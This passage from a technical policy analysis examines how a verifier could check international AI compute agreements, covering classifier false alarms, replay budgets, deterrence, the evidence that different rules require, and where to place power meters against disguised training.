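Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged 3.06% of half-minute windows that contained no training. Suppose a verifier oversees 100,000 GPUs and classifies one randomly chosen half minute from each every day. Even if nobody is cheating, it gets about 3,060 false flags a day. Classifying every half minute would produce almost nine million.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* assumes that one inspector can examine at least 1,000 chips a year. At that pace, checking 3,060 flags a day would take about 1,100 inspectors for a single fleet in which nothing was wrong.

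Now suppose that 1,000 of the GPUs are secretly being used for training, with disguises that the classifier has seen before. It would correctly flag 989 of them and wrongly flag about 3,030 others. About a quarter of the flags would be correct, while only 1% of all the GPUs are secretly training, so checking a flagged GPU is about 25 times as likely to find secret training as checking one at random. If the evader has beaten the classifier completely, checking the flagged GPUs finds nothing.

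Replay can sort the flags before an inspector examines them. It must show both that the declared work produces the recorded output and that it would have kept the GPU busy for the whole half minute. Otherwise the prover could run a small declared job honestly and use the remaining time for something else. If replay wrongly reports a problem in 1% of innocent cases, the 3,060 flags shrink to about 31, which is work for 11 inspectors.

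The second check has to use different evidence from the first. Kimpson tested a classifier that Gargiulo and Kulp had published in 2026 and hardened against disguises. It wrongly flagged every window in which the chip was processing a prompt before generating an answer, even though that work had been declared. In the DeepSeek arrangement behind Cankaya's tap estimate, six of every 32 servers only process prompts. If the classifier made the same mistake there, it would flag nearly 19,000 of 100,000 GPUs, and running it again would flag the same ones. A replay could clear them, and so might retraining the classifier on examples of that work.

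### Dividing the budget

Assume a replay costs $5 and an investigation by inspectors costs $500. The $5 is probably an overestimate. Baker and colleagues price an H100 at $2 an hour, so half a minute on one costs less than two cents, and $5 would cover a replay even if it cost 300 times as much as the original work.

Investigating all 3,060 flags directly would cost $1.53 million a day. Replaying them first costs $15,300, and investigating the 31 that remain costs about the same, for a total of roughly $30,600. Imperfect replay would also miss some true cases. If it caught 95% of the violations it examined, the two steps together would catch 94% of the familiar disguises instead of 98.9%.

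With these figures, each case that the verifier checks costs $5 plus 1% of the price of an investigation. Suppose the verifier has $30,000 a day and first sets aside enough for 30 random draws a day. Over ten days, those 300 draws give it a 95% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 cheating GPUs whose disguise completely fools the classifier. It spends the rest of the money checking flagged cases. If it can't afford to check them all, it raises the classifier's threshold until it can.

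The last column of the table gives the chance of catching a much smaller, ten-GPU job within a day. The evader uses the most successful of the disguises that were new to the classifier. At the original threshold, the classifier would catch this disguise 43% of the time. The calculation assumes that scores are Gaussian and that replay never misses a violation.

| Price of an investigation | Cost per case checked | Cases per day | Random draws | Flagged cases | Chance of catching the ten-GPU job |
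|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $10 | 3,000 | 30 | 2,970 | Over 0.99 |
| $5,000 | $55 | 545 | 30 | 515 | 0.88 |
| $50,000 | $505 | 59 | 30 | 29 | 0.34 |

As investigations become more expensive, the verifier can afford fewer of them, and random draws grow from 1% of the checks to half. The number of random draws stays the same because it depends on the size of the violation and the deadline. The verifier therefore has to investigate fewer flagged cases, which makes small violations harder to catch. A verifier who could wait a month for a 95% chance of catching a violation would need only ten random draws a day, leaving more money to investigate flagged cases.

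The more an investigation costs, the more it is worth spending on cheap steps that could make it unnecessary. For example, the verifier could let the prover correct an honest mistake in its log, such as a wrong batch size, and then have the cluster replay the case for another $5. The hashes would still prevent the prover from changing the recorded input or output. If these corrections cleared nine out of ten innocent mismatches, the cost per case at $50,000 an investigation would drop from $505 to about $55, and the verifier could again afford 545 cases a day.

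### How much detection is enough to deter

Cankaya takes the condition for deterring a covert adversary from Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries*. Cheating doesn't pay if

D × C > G

where D is the probability of detection, C is the cost of being caught and G is the expected gain from cheating. If being caught costs the prover ten times what it hopes to gain, any detection probability above 10% is enough. If it costs only slightly more than the gain, the verifier has to catch nearly every violation.

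The relevant D covers the whole violation. In the most expensive row of the table, the 30 random draws have a 26% chance of catching the thousand-GPU job on a given day. A training run that lasts a month would face 900 draws and have about a one in 8,500 chance of escaping them all. A prover who needs the GPUs for a single day has a 74% chance of escaping, so the same sampling rate may deter a long training run but not a short burst of forbidden use.

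C and G are much harder to estimate than D. C is fairly clear for a company that could lose its licence. But a government that expects advanced AI to decide a contest with its main rival may put G above any penalty the other parties could impose, and then even certain detection won't deter it. The verifier could still respond to the violation, but only if it did so early enough to matter.

The condition also assumes that detection leads to punishment. If the other parties accept the prover's excuse half the time, the expected penalty for a detected violation is half of C. If q is the probability that they hold the prover responsible for a detected violation, the condition becomes D × q × C > G. A system that detects 95% of violations but can prove guilt in only a fifth of those it detects deters no better than one that detects 19% and proves guilt every time.

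### Cheating or a fault

The strongest reason to expect a low q is that a mismatch doesn't show what caused it. As with the network taps, the prover can blame a malfunction, such as a cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory. Cankaya cites the faulty intelligence about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction as a warning against the opposite mistake of treating every fault as cheating.

Cosmic rays are a much less plausible excuse than software bugs or mistakes in the logs. Baker and colleagues cite studies that found about one to thirty memory errors of this kind per billion hours of operation. Even at the higher rate, a fleet of 100,000 devices would have one roughly every two weeks, and it would be very unlikely to fall in one of the sampled half minutes. AI chips under heavy load may have more errors, but a prover who blamed cosmic rays every week would not be believable.

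Several mismatches are more informative than one. If honest mistakes affect 1% of replays, 300 random checks of an honest prover would produce three mismatches on average, and nine or more only about once in 250 such samples. But the verifier has to know the honest rate beforehand, from the tests that Cankaya proposes. A prover planning to cheat would have an incentive to be careless during those tests, so that a high rate of mismatches looked normal later.

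Under the proposal, both sides agree in advance on escalating steps for handling individual cases, like those Baker and colleagues describe. The first step is a request for clarification, which would ideally go through a permanent commission of experts from both sides, as in arms control. If that doesn't settle the matter, the verifier samples more heavily around the suspicious organisation, building or group of chips. The extra samples may reveal a clear pattern or show that the odd result was isolated. Collecting them also takes up the prover's time, which gives an honest prover a reason to keep good records.

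Later steps reveal more of the prover's secrets. A compliance test would normally output a single bit, yes or no. The parties could allow it to output more, but even a few kilobytes might contain a valuable algorithm or some users' data. They could also let people inspect the declared code and data, starting with the prover's own employees who already work with them. As a last resort, the verifier's staff could read the code, which would give up the confidentiality that the rest of the system protects.

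Disputes can leak information, because a verifier's device can send its owner one bit each time it fails on purpose. Cankaya therefore proposes an agreed limit on faults, beyond which the prover may treat the verifier as the suspect.

A prover might also commit many small violations, each too ambiguous to punish. Baker and colleagues suggest applying part of a penalty, or all of it with some probability, so that each unexplained finding raises the expected penalty. This keeps q above zero without requiring proof in each case, but it would sometimes penalize an honest prover with faulty equipment.

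Cankaya wants the procedure to reliably determine whether the cause was technical error or malice. No one has yet written such a procedure for AI chips, and Cankaya leaves the details of an investigation open because they are partly a political question.

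## What the rule requires a monitor to see

Supporters of taps and supporters of cheap sensors disagree partly because they have different rules in mind. Rahman and Tajdari want to know whether a chip is training a model, while Cankaya also wants to know which model it is running and for what purpose. A sensor that detects training perfectly may not help detect fraud.

### A cap on training one model

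An agreement might limit the computation used to train any one model to, say, 10^26 operations. Sometimes a verifier can check this just by counting chips. An A100 performs at most 3.12 × 10^14 operations a second in a 16-bit number format, according to Kimpson and colleagues, so 10,000 of them running at full speed would need just over a year to reach the limit. A site with 1,000 would need about ten years. Scher and Thiergart would set aside sites too small for a large run and concentrate on the rest.

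At a larger site, the least detailed useful signal is an estimate of total operations, which the verifier compares with the declared work. Power meters alone can't make this estimate good enough, however accurate they are. A site with 100,000 A100s can perform almost 10^27 operations a year. Kimpson and colleagues could hide 0.41 times capacity by matching the expected energy, which at this site would be enough for four forbidden runs a year. Their tightest bound, 0.059, would allow only about 0.6 of a run, but it depends on reruns as well as a meter.

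A total also doesn't show how the operator divided the computation among models. Ten models trained with 2 × 10^25 operations each are all permitted, but together they use twice the limit for one model. The operator therefore has to show which operations went into which model. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which the operator keeps a register of what each chip did, the verifier checks it, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. Cheap meters can support such a register but can't replace it at a busy site.

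### A ban on training on certain chips

If an agreement forbids all training on certain chips, the verifier needs only a sign that training is happening, and doesn't have to measure the run or identify the model. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* finds the clearest sign in the optimiser update, the step in which the chip changes the model's weights. The chip briefly draws less power during this step, which inference doesn't have.

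Better cheap sensors could be enough for this rule, because the physical signal contains the information the verifier needs, although forged readings and new disguises are serious problems. An alarm still wouldn't prove that anybody had produced a model. When Kimpson ran training that threw away every update, so that the model learned nothing, the detector flagged every window. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* warns that other jobs with a similar rhythm can also trigger an alarm at a building's meter.

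Exceptions make the ban harder to check. If the agreement allows some fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), the recordings of permitted work that Kimpson's monitor learns from would have to include training. In one test where full fine-tuning made up 7% of the material the monitor learned from, the monitor flagged none of a separate fine-tuning run.

### Permission to run only approved models

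An operator could take an approved model, train it a little further somewhere else, and run the altered copy. The copy has the same number of weights in the same arrangement, so the chip does the same operations in the same order on slightly different numbers. The chip's power, temperature and memory use should look almost identical to when it runs the approved model.

A very precise sensor might still tell the two apart, since the numbers being multiplied affect the energy used. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* cites attacks that recovered a network's design and weights from physical signals. But a sensor that precise could let the verifier steal the model, so the prover would be unlikely to agree to install it.

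Kimpson's probe partly meets the requirement, because it flags anything unlike the declared work. When Kimpson left prompt processing out of the recordings, the detector flagged all of it. But the declared work came from one model with 168 million weights, and the experiment didn't test whether the probe could distinguish one model's answers from another's. An operator serving dozens of models would have to let the verifier record every kind of work those models do.

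To verify compliance with the rule, a monitor needs at least a fingerprint of the approved weights and reruns of some answers to check that those weights produced them. Better power readings can't replace this evidence.

### A ban on certain uses

The same approved model can write a bank's fraud warning or a fraudulent email on the same chips. The two texts may be equally long and take the same amount of computing. To find the violation, the verifier needs the text of at least a sample of requests and answers, and some way of judging what they are for.

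Even text can leave physical traces. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* cites work that reconstructed users' text from a record of which specialised sub-networks in the model had processed it. A sensor that could do this would have to expose what users wrote to detect a forbidden use. It would lose the privacy that makes cheap sensors attractive without gaining the protection of a trusted cluster.

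### Evidence on everything, or one narrow rule

Cankaya considers the secret use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose the hardest violation to catch. Such use needn't change the total number of training operations or the split between training and inference, so neither figure helps much in checking compliance with rules about which models may be used and for what. Cankaya therefore wants evidence that identifies every forward pass. This would be mainly the input and output text, perhaps with hashes of the model's intermediate numbers in case two different computations produce the same text.

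Cankaya argues that once the verifier can catch a forbidden use by rerunning jobs to explain the recorded traffic, it can also catch unapproved models and hidden training. If the rules change, it can write new tests and keep the same hardware. Baker and colleagues similarly regard most rules as versions of one problem, identifying the models, data and code so that the verifier can test them.

The opposing argument is that an agreement can be worth having even if it regulates only training. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that strictly governing even one part of the chain from making AI to using it can be useful. There is no need to police the uses of a dangerous model if nobody trains it. A check for training also reveals less about the prover's business, and Rahman and Tajdari expect governments to be more willing to accept checks that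 protect privacy.

A narrow rule may also be verifiable sooner. Scher and Thiergart think limits on link speeds need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the operator's code. They consider inference harder to monitor, because the verifier has to know about every running copy of a model. But the difference in timing may be small. Cankaya wants taps that operators can install within weeks or months, while telemetry from every chip depends on protected hardware that doesn't exist. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computing can't be verified today, but could be after five years of serious effort.

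Cankaya is right about rules on models and uses, since totals don't contain the necessary information, but a ban on training doesn't necessarily require the same evidence. A verifier that collected users' text to enforce such a ban would spend money on information it doesn't need and ask the prover to take an unnecessary risk. The narrow rule's main weakness is that it may not achieve its purpose. Baker and colleagues point out that a verifier can confirm that a run stayed below a limit without showing that the limit deals with the danger. As algorithms improve, a run below 10^26 operations may produce the kind of model the limit was supposed to prevent.

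### Training that looks like inference

Reinforcement learning makes it harder to distinguish training from inference, as the narrow rule requires. A model writes many answers, a program or another model scores them, and the weights change to make high-scoring answers more likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from such training, reports that generating answers takes most of the time. Generating answers is inference, and a sensor would register it as such.

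Suppose a chip alternates between generating answers for two minutes and updating the weights for thirty seconds. An always-on sensor has thirty seconds to detect the training in each cycle. But a verifier who classifies one random thirty-second window a day would capture at least half of an update only one time in five.

The published test closest to reinforcement learning is in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. It used a disguise that mixed a great deal of inference with brief updates to a small set of added weights. A classifier that hadn't seen the disguise detected it 48% to 88% of the time, and adding a rule based on the dip in power during an update raised this to at least 98%. A fast probe may therefore be able to detect reinforcement learning, provided an update falls within the recording. Every five-second training recording in the original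 collection contained a complete update, but recordings of real reinforcement learning might not. Neither that collection nor the runs listed by Rahman and Tajdari include reinforcement learning.

The operator could also generate answers on one group of chips and update the weights on another. The first group would never update weights, so using it might not break a ban on training. The updating chips would be as conspicuous as before, but there would be fewer of them to find.

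A cap on computation has to specify whether generating answers counts. Training on a token takes about three times as many operations as generating it, so a run that trains once on every answer spends a quarter of its operations on generation. If the run trains on only one answer in four, generation takes four operations for every three of training, and a cap that ignored generation would miss 57% of the computation.

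Reinforcement learning is easier to detect with evidence on each job, though detection isn't automatic. A prover could falsely declare the generated answers as ordinary service to users. But the weights change with every update, so an exact rerun with the approved weights would stop matching. A more tolerant comparison might miss the first small changes. The new weights also have to be sent repeatedly to the chips generating the answers, and taps inside the site could record that traffic. Reinforcement learning therefore strengthens Cankaya's case. Scher and Thiergart already accept that future agreements may have to cover inference and post-training, the training that follows a model's main run.

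### Training spread over many sites

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish training across several clusters from training on computers that a community contributes. They warn that both methods could make training harder to detect and help developers with compute structuring, which means splitting a run so that each part stays below a reporting threshold.

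*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites research in which large-scale training needed only about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between chips. Limits on link speed might therefore have to be a hundred times tighter, which could start to interfere with permitted inference. It remains unclear whether these methods can produce models that keep up with the leading ones. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that they can, with little loss of efficiency, and conclude that agreements must cover small data centres too.

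In the thousand-rack example, the hidden workload occupies m = 10 racks in one hall. The table shows how the formula for random coverage changes if the prover moves some of them elsewhere. Each system still raises 0.1 false alarms a day.

| Hidden racks left in the hall (m) | 100 good monitors | 1,000 cheap sensors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

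When m is small, the detection probability is close to m · (n/N) · p, so halving m nearly halves it for both systems. The good monitors still do better, and the cheap sensors gain less from pooling.

Spreading the hidden racks across sites doesn't protect the prover if every site is monitored equally well. One hidden rack in each of ten such halls gives the good monitors ten separate chances, and their overall detection probability is again 0.63. Spreading them out does help the prover if some sites are exempt, if inspectors don't share their findings, or if the original budget has to cover all ten halls. In that last case, a hundred good monitors spread over 10,000 racks would catch the run with a probability of 0.09, and a thousand cheap sensors would catch it with a probability of 0.03.

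Long runs partly make up for this. If the verifier moves the good monitors at random every day, and each day gives an independent chance of catching a single hidden rack in one hall, the probability of catching it rises from about 0.10 on one day to about 0.95 over a month. A forbidden use may be over in seconds, so waiting doesn't help catch it.

Splitting a run across sites creates new evidence for taps on the outside links, because the sites have to exchange their progress. A copy of a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Sending one every hour needs 0.31 Gb/s, about 40% of the traffic a 256-chip unit would normally send. Even hundredfold compression would leave 3 Mb/s, about 80 times what the prover could hide in the unit's answers if a rerun left 0.1 bits per token unexplained.

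Distributed training makes accurate taps more informative, but it also costs more to monitor, because every site needs taps, physical protection and access to a trusted cluster. Scher and Thiergart give a site with 5,000 chips as an example of one that could contribute to a large distributed run, so there may be many sites to equip.

The four rules need different evidence, and so favour different monitors:

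| Rule | Minimum evidence | Kind of monitor it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the computation used to train one model | A chip count at small sites; at large ones, total operations and a checked record of which model they went into | Cheap meters, with reruns of sampled work at large sites |
| Ban on training on certain chips | A sign that the chips are updating a model's weights | Many cheap sensors, always on and fast enough to detect short updates |
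| Permission to run only approved models | A fingerprint of the weights and reruns of sampled answers | A few accurate taps and a trusted cluster |
| Ban on certain uses of approved models | The text of sampled requests and answers | Accurate taps on all outside links, and a trusted cluster to examine the text |

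## Where to place power meters: chip, rack or building

Power meters can help check the first two of these rules, the cap and the ban on training. The value of an accurate monitor depends on where it is placed. For example, a power meter on a building's supply covers every chip inside, while one on a rack covers only a few dozen.

A hidden workload increases total power draw if it runs on idle chips, but may hardly change it if it replaces declared work. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of servers with four H100s each. An idle server drew about 420 watts and one answering a steady stream of users drew about 2.8 kW, so secret work on an idle server could add more than 2 kW. A job that trained an image generator on 16 servers peaked at about 48 kW, or 3 kW per server. Replacing inference with training would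 therefore change the reading much less, and a meter could reveal the swap only if the power followed a different pattern over time.

### The same workload at three levels

Suppose a building uses 100 MW, and 512 of its GPUs run a hidden workload that adds to the declared load. If each GPU accounts for 1.4 kW, including its share of the other equipment in the rack, together they draw about 0.72 MW. The assumed power per GPU is realistic. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) gives power budgets of 49.6 and 56.2 kW for racks of 36 recent Nvidia GPUs, which is 1.4 to 1.6 kW per GPU.

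Class 0.2S, a standard grade of electricity meter, allows an error of about 0.2% at normal loads, which is 0.2 MW in this building. If that were the standard deviation and there were no other uncertainty, the separation would be 3.6 and the verifier would have a good chance of noticing the extra load.

However, the declared work doesn't draw a constant 100 MW. Users arrive and leave, jobs start and finish, and the verifier can't predict all of it. If the unexplained part has a standard deviation of 3%, or 3 MW, then

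d′ = 0.72 / √(3² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.24

A perfect meter would also give 0.24, because the noise comes from the workload. A better instrument would measure that noise more precisely but not reduce it. A meter closer to the chip picks up less power use from unrelated work.

The table assumes the same 3% swing at every level. In the first two rows, the whole hidden workload is behind one meter. In the last row, the prover spreads it over 28 racks, adding 26 kW to each. The last column assumes one reading a day and allows 0.1 false alarms a day for the whole building.

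| Position | Load behind each meter | Meters needed | Unexplained swing | Extra load | d′ | Detection probability in a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building supply | 100 MW | 1 | 3 MW | 0.72 MW | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Section of the building | 6 MW | 17 | 0.18 MW | 0.72 MW | 4.0 | 0.93 |
| Rack | 130 kW | 770 | 3.9 kW | 26 kW | 6.7 | Over 0.99 |

The building meter would raise an alarm on 15% of days with a hidden workload and 10% of days without one, so an alarm would be only weak evidence of one. The rack meters do far better, and they don't need to be especially accurate, since a 1% error would lower the separation only from 6.7 to 6.3.

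The assumption of equal swings favours the rack meters, because fluctuations partly cancel when many racks share a supply. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) examines this smoothing for inference. If the racks varied independently, a 3% swing in the building would imply an 83% swing in each of the 770 racks, and rack meters would be useless. Racks on the same job vary together, so the actual swing per rack lies somewhere between 3% and 83%. At 10%, the rack meters together would detect the workload with probability 0.76. At 20%, the probability would be 0.11, slightly lower than with the single building meter. The case for metering every rack therefore depends on how well the verifier can predict one rack's power draw.

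Even the 3% for the building requires good predictions. Vercellino and colleagues fed their measurements into a simulation of a 10 MW site running a mix of training and fine-tuning. Over a year, the standard deviation of the site's power was 0.85 to 1.91 MW, or roughly 9% to 19% of its rated power, depending on how busy it was. To reduce the unexplained standard deviation to 3% of rated power, the declared schedule would have to account for about 88% to 98% of the variance.

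### Waiting for more readings

If the hidden workload keeps running, the verifier can average the building meter's readings. The separation grows with the square root of the number of independent readings, so averaging 240 readings raises it from 0.24 to about 3.7 (0.24 × √240). At one reading a minute, that takes four hours.

But successive readings are seldom independent. A job that draws more power than expected this minute will probably do so in the next one too, and the simulated sites had daily and weekly patterns that came from their users' habits. Suppose each minute's error has a correlation of r with the one before, and the correlation fades by the same factor with each further minute. Then n readings contain about as much information as

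n · (1 − r) / (1 + r)

independent ones. With r = 0.9, the 240 readings are worth about 13, and the separation is only 0.85. The verifier would have to wait more than three days to reach 3.7.

Watching for longer doesn't reduce a steady bias. If the verifier's model of the declared work is always wrong by about 1 MW, in a direction the verifier doesn't know, the separation can't exceed 0.72 however long it watches. A meter's calibration error is also largely a steady bias, so the meter's accuracy begins to matter once the verifier has averaged away the other noise. After 240 independent readings, a meter with a 0.2% error gives a separation of 2.6, while one with a 1% error gives 0.7.

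The verifier can cancel a meter's constant bias by comparing this week's reading with last week's. This reveals a workload that started between the two, but not one that was already running at the first reading, because the baseline includes it.

### What a fuller declaration is worth

Predicting power draw more accurately also reduces the unexplained swing. Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*, compared two ways of predicting the energy that a server with eight H100s uses for training. Predictions from the manufacturer's rated power were off by 27% to 37% on average, while those from a model that used the number of operations and the type of neural network were off by 11.4%. If the errors are Gaussian and the same percentages apply to the 130 kW rack, knowing the computation raises the separation for an extra 26 kW from about 0.5 to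 1.4. That is a bigger gain than any meter could provide, though still well short of the 6.7 in the table.

Details of the declared work matter because the energy per operation varies widely. On an A100, Kimpson and colleagues measured between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules per operation, depending mostly on the number format. If the verifier can confirm that the work used a particular 16-bit format, the range narrows to between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules. A prover can still choose values that take little energy to multiply, run the declared work at 1.10 picojoules per operation, and claim that it took 2.19. This frees 1.09 picojoules per declared operation, enough for about two hidden operations in a faster 8-bit format at 0.51 picojoules each.

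The hidden work also needs time on the chip. If the declared work fills a share h of the chip's capacity, and the hidden format is twice as fast, then

hidden work ≤ 2 · (1 − h)

in units of the chip's full output in the declared format. More declared work frees more energy but leaves less time, and the two limits meet at h = 0.42. That is where the worst case of 1.16 comes from. A chip that is fully busy with declared work has no room for any more, so a hidden workload has to replace something. A verifier who knows how long the declared work really takes can therefore rule out a good deal of added work that the energy reading alone would allow.

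Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to classify a state's workloads from power alone, but more feasible if the verifier had temporary access to the code. The verifier could then record the power draw of the declared work on the prover's own equipment. Getting this access once may help more than a better meter would, although the prover would have to reveal some of its secrets.

### Recognising a replacement by its rhythm

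When the total doesn't change, the verifier has to look for a pattern. In large training jobs, all the chips calculate, pause to exchange results, and calculate again, so their combined power rises and falls. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that an H100's power can fall by 80% almost instantly when the exchange begins, and that a job with 50,000 GPUs might drop from 35 MW to 7 MW.

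Inference is less synchronised across a fleet than training. Patel and colleagues, whose work Vercellino and colleagues review, found that training in cloud data centres left only about 3% of the power capacity unused at its peaks, because all the servers peaked together. Inference left about 21% unused, since servers peaked at different times.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* uses this rhythm, which repeats about once a second. Its method, which comes from sonar and the search for gravitational waves, has three steps:

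1. Divide five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds, and calculate how strongly the power varies at each of 23 frequencies.
2. Compare each frequency with the median for its frame. The logarithm of the ratio is the contrast, L.
3. Find the path through the frames with the highest total contrast, subtracting a penalty of one for each step to a neighbouring frequency.

The score for N frames is

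V = (1/N) · max [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

where kⱼ is the frequency chosen in frame j. Training produces a strong rhythm that drifts slowly, for instance when one overheated chip delays all the others, and the path can follow it. Inference has no such rhythm, because the mix of requests changes at every step. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. A simpler test that looked for a fixed frequency fell from 98% to 23% once the rhythm drifted by 0.4 cycles a second.

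For this method, the meter's speed matters more than its accuracy. It must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. A meter that averages over a whole second combines the high and low parts of a one-second cycle, which cancels the signal, and in the simulations detection fell to 32%.

Many meters in use report too slowly. The cloud company Nebius supplied rack readings every 20 seconds or every minute for the experiments in *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026). On the Kuma computing cluster in *Green500* (2026), the power distribution units in all ten racks sample power 4,000 times a second but report only once a second. Equipment like this might need only a change to how it reports readings, which would cost much less than new meters. The verifier would still have to protect it from the operator.

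In the main simulations, the training run used 90% of the site's peak power. The method still caught every run when the researchers reduced that share to 20%, but they didn't test smaller shares. The 512 GPUs in the example account for 0.7% of the building's power. For them to make up at least 20% of the power on one meter, each meter could cover at most about 3.6 MW. The building would then need 28 meters, and the prover would have to keep the workload in one place.

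Metering individual chips is not clearly better for detecting this rhythm. An A100 training alone has no other chips to wait for, and its power rose and fell by only about 0.4% within each cycle. When N chips train together, the rhythm grows in proportion to N, while unrelated fluctuations in the chips' power grow roughly as √N. A meter therefore detects the rhythm best when it covers the whole synchronised group and little else. A fast probe on each chip uses other evidence, such as the brief dip in power when the weights change.

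The prover can blur the rhythm by varying how much text the chips process between weight updates. This disguise escaped detection for a day in about one run in seven. The test would never have flagged 25 of the 200 simulated runs, because their five-minute scores were too close to those of honest inference. In a small experiment, however, training with this disguise needed 93% more computation to reach the same result. Honest sites can also have rhythms. The A100's power controller produces one at 0.31 to 0.45 cycles a second whenever the load varies. A verifier could keep a list of such rhythms to ignore, but a prover who knew the list could shift its training rhythm to match one of them.

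All the detection rates come from simulated power data. The model of training power uses published measurements, but the researchers devised the model of inference power themselves and have not checked it against a real site.

### Batteries between the chips and the meter

Batteries may be a cheaper way to disguise a training run's power use than changing the training itself. A battery can charge while the chips pause and discharge while they compute, so that a meter upstream shows a flat load. Operators also have a legitimate reason to install batteries, since sudden swings of many megawatts can damage grid equipment.

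Suppose a GPU draws P watts while calculating, for a share ρ of each cycle of T seconds, and its power falls by a share δ during the pause. Flattening the cycle takes

δ · P · ρ · (1 − ρ) · T joules

With P = 1,400, T = 1 and the simulation's typical fall of 30%, flattening the cycle would take between 67 and 104 joules per GPU, depending on ρ. An 80% fall would take about three times as much. Nvidia's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes power supplies that already hold 65 joules per GPU, which isn't quite enough to flatten the 30% cycle but could weaken the signal considerably.

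Larger energy stores are not very expensive. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype that can smooth up to 10 kW and uses $3,500 of parts. Covering 0.72 MW would take 72 of them, or about $250,000 in parts. The 512 GPUs would cost $15.4 million at $30,000 each, so disguising the work this way would add less than 2% to their price. Disguising it by varying the work instead nearly doubles the computation needed.

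The verifier can respond by putting the meter between the energy store and the chips. This should work, because in Nvidia's test, with the same workload on the same rack, the power entering the new power supplies was much smoother, but the power leaving them still had all its spikes. The verifier could also meter the store itself, because it has to charge and discharge in time with the training.

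The location of the store therefore determines how far down the meter has to go:

- A battery for the whole site hides the rhythm from the meter on the incoming supply, but not from meters on sections or racks. *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) explains that ordinary backup batteries last only minutes and aren't meant for repeated smoothing, so operators install dedicated ones.
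- Batteries in each rack, as in *EasyRider*, can spread a sudden drop over 30 seconds or more. Only a meter inside the rack, after the battery, still registers the original swing.
- Capacitors in the power supply handle the fastest changes. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) notes that they tolerate very frequent charging but can't supply power for minutes.

Batteries hide the rhythm of a workload's power draw much better than they hide added energy use. The hidden workload in the example uses about 17 megawatt-hours a day. A battery that stores that much could hold the meter reading down for one day, but it would then have to recharge, and losses would slightly raise total energy use. Smoothing therefore mainly makes it harder to detect workloads that replace declared work.

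### Estimating power from heat

Nearly all the electricity becomes heat, so the verifier can estimate power from the cooling water:

power = flow × heat capacity × rise in temperature

A site needs about 2,400 kilograms of water a second to carry away 100 MW of heat if the water warms by 10°C. An error of 0.1°C in measuring that rise changes the power estimate by 1%, or 1 MW, which is more than the hidden workload. Errors in measuring the flow add to this, and the water and pipes warm up too slowly to show a power pattern that repeats every second. A cooling estimate can still expose a large forgery in the electrical readings.

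Infrared and satellite images are even cruder, since weather and cooling system design affect how warm a building looks from outside. In this example, an estimate from orbit accurate to within 10% could be off by 10 MW, about 14 times the hidden workload. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a less robust supplement to their six main layers.

### Choosing the positions

The verifier can buy meters one at a time, as Ramon and colleagues' procedure does with sensors, but rank the positions by added coverage per dollar:

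value of a position = newly covered load / cost of the meter

After each purchase, the verifier has to recalculate the value of the remaining options. A meter on a cable that supplies 6 MW adds only 3 MW of coverage if earlier meters already cover half of that power.

The method also needs a rule for what counts as covered. Suppose a load counts only if the hidden 0.72 MW would produce a separation of at least 4. The building meter then covers nothing, although all the power passes through it. A section meter covers 6 MW. If it costs $10,000, like the good monitor in the thousand-rack example, it covers 0.6 MW per $1,000, while a $1,000 rack meter covers 0.13 MW. The method therefore selects 17 section meters for $170,000 instead of 770 rack meters for $770,000.

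Section meters are a sound choice only if the hidden workload has to stay in one section. If the prover could spread it over 28 racks in different sections, each section's load would rise by about 50 kW, and the section meters' separation would fall to about 0.3, while the rack meters' separation would still be 6.7. Section meters are suited to detecting training that depends on fast links between neighbouring racks, while rack meters protect better against work that the prover can divide up.

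If the money runs out before every section has a meter, the verifier should move the meters at random, so that no section stays safe for the prover. Suppose it can afford only five meters for the 17 sections and moves them every day. They then cover any given section with probability 5/17, and after ten days the chance of having covered the hidden workload at least once is

1 − (12/17)¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

The prover gains nothing by moving the workload around, because it can't predict the next day's positions. Instead of choosing sections with equal probability, the verifier could do better by visiting those with fast links more often, as long as it still visits every section.

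Random placement works only if the prover can't find out where the meters are in time to move its workload elsewhere. The verifier could install identical sealed boxes in every section and put meters in five of them. The prover could still inspect the design and take some of the boxes apart without learning which ones are in use on a given day.

The incoming supply is the exception, since a fixed, accurate meter is worth having there. If every section has a meter, and separate meters cover the cooling and other equipment, their readings should add up to the building's total after allowing for known losses. A gap means that power is leaving through an unmetered cable. The total and the sum measure the same load at the same moment, so the 3 MW swing in the declared work cancels out and only meter error remains. An unmetered branch drawing 0.72 MW gives a separation of about 3.5 with meters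 accurate to 0.2%, and 0.7 with meters accurate to 1%. The check doesn't cover power from a hidden generator, because that power doesn't pass through the incoming supply.

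## Whether cheap sensors fail together

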